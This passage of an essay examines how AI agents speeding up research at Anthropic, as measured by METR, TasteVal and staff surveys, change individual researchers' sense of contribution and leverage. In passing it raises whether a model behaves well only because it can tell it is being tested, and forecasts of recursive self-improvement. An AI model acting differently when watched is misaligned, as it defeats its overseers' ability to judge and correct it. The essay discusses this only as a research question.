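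These campaigns are only the part of researchers' influence that outsiders can see. Bahat points out that employees affect what a lab builds, how it tests a new model and whom it hires, and that even fairly new recruits can have an immediate effect. A researcher who adds a test for deception to the standard checks may affect every later model, and she may need only her manager's approval.

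## What happens to the sense of contribution when AI does the research?

A researcher who wants to test a model for deception can now get another model to write the test. Frontier labs run their models as agents. A person describes a task, and the agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again, sometimes for hours. The production example treated researchers and compute as separate inputs, but a lab can now use some of the chips it bought for training to do work it used to hire people for.

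The researcher's job moves towards choosing problems, describing experiments and checking the results. One researcher may think of the AI agents as her staff, while another in the same job may think she is training her replacement.

### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR, which studied the NanoGPT speedrun, has looked more closely than any other outside group at how much AI helps a lab. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't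 have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index of model capabilities. Index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

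Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. The published assessment measures the company's progress but includes nothing on how much any one person contributed to it.

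In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated what the doubling means for individual researchers. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times the labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

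Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, trebling progress takes more than seven times the labour if research compute stays fixed, but only three times the labour if research compute also trebles. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

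Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. But people are bad at estimating such gains. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and when METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers declined because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their refusal suggests that they find the tools valuable, but it also makes the measurement unreliable.

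An estimate based on code output is more cautious. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

### Who chooses the better experiment?

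Many researchers would say that the important part of their job has always been taste, not writing code. Taste here means judging which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests everything in that list except the choice of problem. Its eight open-ended tasks cover subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. A person or a model describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one for all participants, builds and runs it on a single H100 chip. The person or model reads the report and designs the next experiment, until they have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

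Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

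This result is uncomfortable for anyone whose sense of impact comes from designing good experiments. But the quality of the models' final answers, compared with the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration. Recently, the models have improved mostly by reaching a good result sooner. The tasks also give quick, clear feedback, unlike a question such as whether a model behaves well only because it can tell it's being tested.

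The experts also couldn't use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results, so TasteVal compares a person alone with a model alone. A researcher wondering whether she still matters would want to know how much better a model does with her than without her.

Judgement about which problems to choose is harder to test. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with them only 77% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers could also score badly, because the test measures agreement with them.

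*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes another Anthropic experiment, which used real research sessions. The company's researchers picked moments when a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, judged whose step was better. This selection clearly favors the model, because it leaves out every moment when the person was right and the model would have gone wrong.

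### What Anthropic's staff said

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

They also estimated that 27% of the work Claude helped with wouldn't have happened otherwise. This rough estimate is encouraging, although some of the extra work consisted of conveniences such as interactive charts.

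More than half of respondents said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to AI. They mostly kept design and high-level decisions for themselves, but many said the boundary kept shifting. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use between February and August 2025.

Many people could now do things outside their speciality. One engineer who normally worked on servers produced a complex user interface and told the surprised designers, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." The engineer had achieved something new but apparently didn't feel entitled to the credit. Others worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. If they could no longer recognise bad results, they could lose influence over the work without noticing.

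Feelings about the craft were divided. Someone who had been programming for 25 years said feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction, and called the change "the end of an era for me". Another had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited, because they found they liked what code let them do more than they liked writing it. By that account, researchers who mainly want to affect how AI turns out should find the change easier than those who love programming.

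Some interviewees missed their colleagues. One sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came for help less often, even though the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. Helping a colleague is one of the few ways people at a large lab can see their work make a difference, so this may be a bigger loss than it sounds. About half of all interviewees said collaboration on their team hadn't changed.

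Many were unsure about their careers. One was optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Another said it felt like coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job.

About half of the answers came from people who responded to a general appeal on the company's messaging channels, and the rest came from the 31% who replied out of 207 people the team contacted directly. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* began by asking for the respondent's name, which probably discouraged criticism of the company's main product. Anthropic also gives few counts for the interviews, so the person mourning the end of an era could be one of three who felt that way or one of 30. The models have become far more capable since the survey. The later figures, for merged code and the twelvefold speed-up, measure output but not how people feel about it.

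### Does the work still feel like one's own?

Experiments with other workers suggest that handing work to AI can weaken the feeling of having done it. Cavanaugh writes in *Good at Something* that a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* found that people's self-efficacy, sense of ownership and sense of meaning all fell when they gave their work to AI, and partly recovered when they collaborated with it instead. She doesn't give the number of participants, the tasks or the size of the drop, so her summary is weak evidence for anything beyond the direction of the effect.

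A more informative 2025 paper in the same journal, by Suqing Wu and colleagues, reports four online experiments with about 3,500 people on tasks such as writing emails and performance reviews. AI help improved the work. But when people moved to a different task without AI, they felt more bored and less motivated, and the earlier help did not improve their performance. Fiona Draxler and colleagues found in 2024 that people felt more ownership of a text written with AI when they had more influence over it.

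MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data behind *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited 2024 paper whose author had been a doctoral student there. The paper's finding that 82% of materials researchers were less satisfied with their work after AI took over much of the idea generation should therefore be ignored.

Writing an email for an experiment is also very different from spending a month directing agents at a problem one has chosen. The TasteVal experts would have been better people to ask how much a result felt like their own, because they decided on every experiment but wrote none of the code.

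### Does each person matter more or less?

Suppose AI increases a 1,000-person lab's research labour tenfold while its compute for experiments stays the same. With the exponent on compute at 0.7, as before, the lab's output roughly doubles, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The effect of adding one more researcher depends on whether the agents can do the work without her.

| How the agents work | Lab's output | Effect of one more researcher |
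|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Agents make each person ten times as productive | 1,995 | 0.60 |
| Agents work alone, like 9,000 extra researchers | 1,995 | 0.06 |

If agents achieve nothing useful without a person to direct them, the researcher matters twice as much as before. If they do as well without her, she is one of 10,000 and matters a fifth as much, so the belief that she is insignificant is much closer to true. The lab's output is the same in both cases, so she can't use an estimate for the whole company to work out which one she is in.

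METR found that AI couldn't yet do the most important work alone, which suggests that Anthropic was nearer to the first situation in October 2026. A researcher there can probably test an idea without persuading five colleagues to help, as she once would have had to. She needs fewer colleagues but more chips, because the agents use compute too. Her independence therefore depends on how much compute her managers allocate to her.

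The second situation could arrive suddenly. Suppose a project takes ten days of a researcher's time. If agents take over nine of those days, she can direct ten projects in the time one used to take. If they take over all but a tenth of a day, she can direct 100, given enough compute to run them. If they take over the last tenth as well, she is no longer needed. Her influence would be greatest just before it vanished, so a researcher who feels more powerful than she did last year can't assume that this will continue.

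*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Extrapolation is a crude way to forecast this, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

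A lab could test whether its researchers still matter by giving the same problems to agents working alone and to agents directed by randomly chosen researchers. The researchers would still matter if the directed agents did clearly better and the results varied a lot depending on who directed them. The lab would have to repeat the test often, because the answer could change as the agents improve. In chess, people working with a program could beat the program alone for some years, until programs became so strong that human advice stopped helping.

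The figures that labs currently propose to publish would be less informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute. If AI performed 95% of the work, that figure wouldn't show whether the remaining 5% was a formality or the decisions that everything else depends on. The division of compute would at least show whose projects the agents were working on. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped that part midway through.

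Researchers' leverage over their employers also depends on how much of the work AI agents can do without them. If agents can do most of an objector's job, the company loses little when she leaves, and it can carry out a project that people refuse to work on with a few willing managers and a lot of chips. But if agents still need good direction, the people who can provide it will be even harder to replace than they are now.
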